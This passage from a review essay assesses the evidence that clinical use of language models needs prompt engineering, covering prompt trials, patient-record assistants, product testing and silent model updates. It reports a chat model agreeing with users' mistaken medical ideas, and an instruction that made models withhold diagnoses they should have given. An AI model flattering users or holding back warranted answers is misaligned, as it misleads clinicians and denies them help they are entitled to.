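The evidence on plain prompts is also limited. Of 45 studies of zero-shot or few-shot prompting, 22 gave results for only one prompt and didn't explain how they had chosen it. A study with only one prompt can't show that prompt design improves results. Ten studies assigned the model a role, but Zaghir and colleagues found only one that measured the effect of the role separately, and the improvement was negligible. The review covers studies up to early 2024, mostly of versions of ChatGPT from that time.

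### Four claims in one

"Clinical use requires prompt engineering" can mean at least four things:

- Clinicians must write elaborate prompts.
- Clinicians must give the model the relevant facts.
- Whoever builds a clinical product must test its prompts and control changes to them.
- Whoever evaluates a model must report the prompts and try more than one.

The evidence for these claims differs a great deal, and a study that supports one of them often gets cited for another.

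### Elaborate prompts written by clinicians

The case that clinical use requires prompt engineering is weak. On exam questions, the gains from elaborate prompts have shrunk to a point or two on newer models. Expert-built prompts can also backfire. *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (Chai and Zomorrodi, 2025) found that, on patient cases from the MSD Manual, Medprompt helped with choosing tests but had "mixed and sometimes adverse effects" on the other decisions. A busy doctor writing prompts by hand is unlikely to do better.

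Advocates of training often cite the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored far below the model alone, but the trial did not test whether poor prompts were the reason. A direct test would give two groups of doctors the same chatbot and teach only one group to prompt. Two newer trials come close, but they had no untrained group, so they cannot show what the training added. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 AI-trained physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared correct AI advice with faulty advice among doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course that included prompt engineering.

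*From Tool to Teammate* shows that clinicians can benefit from a model without writing an elaborate prompt. In this trial, 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with either their usual resources or a custom version of GPT that the designers had already prompted. The clinician and the model first assessed the case separately, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the model gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave its opinion second, and 75% with their usual resources. The model alone scored 90%. The trial had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the design.

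### The relevant facts

The idea that clinicians must supply the facts has much better support, and the tutorials are most convincing on this point. A model can't adjust a drug dose for a kidney problem that the prompt doesn't mention.

But knowing which facts matter mostly takes medical knowledge. *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, a study of students who used chatbots to learn, reports that those with a stronger grasp of biochemistry wrote more precise prompts and were better at catching errors, while weaker students struggled to direct the model. These findings come from students' own accounts, not a controlled test, but they suggest that a separate prompting course would add little for someone who doesn't know the subject.

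Software can also supply some of the patient's details. Duke University's health system runs Scout, an assistant that searches a patient's notes, laboratory results, medications and imaging reports over several steps and cites what it finds. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes its use across several hospitals and compares it with Stanford's similar ChatEHR. Doctors using such a system no longer have to type in the kidney function, but they still have to add anything that isn't in the record, such as what the patient said this morning. The study covers adoption, use and computing demand, but it did not re-test Scout's accuracy or measure patient outcomes, so it can't show how much the wording of doctors' questions matters.

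### Prompts inside a product

Prompts may still matter in clinical use even if they bring only small gains on exams. Takahashi, von Liechti and Tarshizi (2025), in *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*, recommend prompt training for physicians but point out that the best-known gains come from multiple-choice tests. Doctors type unstructured questions without a list of options, and there is much less evidence on those. Exam results may therefore not carry over to free text, whether or not they show a gain.

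The best recent free-text test, *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), found large effects. It gave four current models questions from physicians, health conversations and diagnostic cases, many of them with facts missing. The standard prompt asked for an accurate and safe answer. The other prompt told the model to list the available and missing evidence, judge whether it had enough, and avoid a firm diagnosis or treatment if it didn't. Another model, GPT-5.4-nano, labelled an answer unsafe if it was firm despite insufficient information and neither made the uncertainty clear nor asked for what was missing.

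| Model | Unsafe answers, standard prompt | Unsafe answers, added instruction | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | 19.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 |
| All four | 49.3% | 24.7% | 24.7 |

The models also asked for missing information in 63.8% of replies, up from 10.6%. An instruction that the clinician never sees can therefore get a model to ask for facts the clinician left out.

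On cases with complete information, the instruction lowered the share of correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%, because the models now held back when they should have answered. GPT-5.5's share barely fell, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell by 58 points. A developer who tested this instruction on GPT-5.5 and later switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash would make the product much less accurate on such cases without changing the prompt.

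The absolute rates of unsafe answers are overestimates. Three physicians reviewed a sample and found that the grading model had flagged every answer they considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered safe. With a different grader, Claude Sonnet 5, the measured reduction was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. The direction of the effect still seems reliable. Afrasyab also tested a prompt that kept the same four headings but told the models to commit to an answer, and the unsafe share rose to 79.8%, compared with 46.7% under the standard prompt.

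An average gain can also hide rare losses. The added instruction turned 348 unsafe answers into safe ones and 52 safe answers into unsafe ones. Some of those 52 changes are probably random variation between replies, and a developer would have to read them to find out. Small tests will usually miss such cases. If a new prompt causes no serious error in *n* test cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% interval), or about 11% for a 28-question test. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes roughly 3,000 cases with no serious errors.

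Other studies support testing the finished product, including the format of its replies. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) reports that a structured system prompt significantly raised DeepSeek-R1's safety and effectiveness scores on 60 clinical cases. But the benchmark also used DeepSeek-R1 as a judge, so the model may have graded its own answers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment in radiology, found that the format of a model's advice had a large effect on physicians' accuracy. A standard answer raised accuracy by 5.0 points over no advice, and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically reliable.

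In hospitals that already use these tools, the institution does much of the prompt engineering. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of software that drafts replies to patients' messages. Live pilots often used a version of GPT-4 that the hospital had customised, and several studies stressed revising prompts repeatedly and adding context, such as the doctor's latest assessment. Clinicians still used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. The drafts tended to be longer than the clinicians' own replies, and time savings were inconsistent.

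### Hidden instructions and model updates

A commercial chatbot also has a system prompt, which is instructions that the company places before whatever the user types. Users of public tools usually can't change it, as Takahashi and colleagues note, and the company can rewrite it or replace the model at any time. A prompt that a doctor has carefully refined may therefore produce different answers a month later.

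*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* describes how GPT-4o became so agreeable in the chat interface that it might have endorsed a user's mistaken medical idea. The API version never had this fault, so testing through the API would have missed it. Scores on the benchmark also differed between the July and October 2024 releases of Claude 3.5, although both had the same name.

*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* put the same 12 scenarios to three chatbots in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes brought the advice closer to the guidelines and others moved it further away. With so few scenarios, it is hard to tell whether the changes came from model updates or from ordinary variation between replies.

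In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 1,046 phone calls with heart patients. The task was to decide from each transcript whether the patient had, for instance, died or gone into hospital. GPT-4's results with the same zero-shot prompt differed significantly between tests in 2023, 2024 and 2025. That prompt scored higher (87.6%) than one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one with a solved example.

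A clinician can't do much about this, but the organisation that deploys the model can. Chishti (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, notes that hosted models change without a new version number, and proposes that deployers write down how the model may behave, test it by type of risk, and block updates that fail. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of test cases that runs automatically whenever the model, prompt template, retrieval method or document collection changes. The tests are meant to catch new factual errors or weaker refusals, not to check for identical text each time.

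*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that if a language model does the grading, its developer may update the grader too. Fixed cases with clinicians' labels can show that the grader has changed, but not whether it is still reliable for the hospital's current patients, so clinicians also need to review new cases. The Swedish benchmark suggests another option, running an open model on the hospital's own computers and controlling the system prompt directly. These are researchers' proposals, not regulations.

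### Prompts in evaluations

There is as strong a case for reporting and varying prompts as for testing them in products, because changing the prompt can change the order of models in a ranking. The review's error with the dental figures shows another risk. Measuring a prompt's effect requires the same model's scores with and without it, which the original table provides.

Zaghir and colleagues recommend that authors describe how they developed their prompts and include baselines. They also object to the label "zero-shot" for prompts that a team refined on labelled examples. Such a prompt contains no labelled examples, but the team needed many to write it, and a clinic without them couldn't repeat the process.

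A report should also give the model's version and the date of the test. Zhang (2026) argues in *Same Name, Moving Target*, a letter about a review of mental health studies, that pooling results for "GPT-4" mixes several different models. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that later models did better on average but varied widely, and it advises hospitals to freeze the version they use and retest on their own reports before upgrading.
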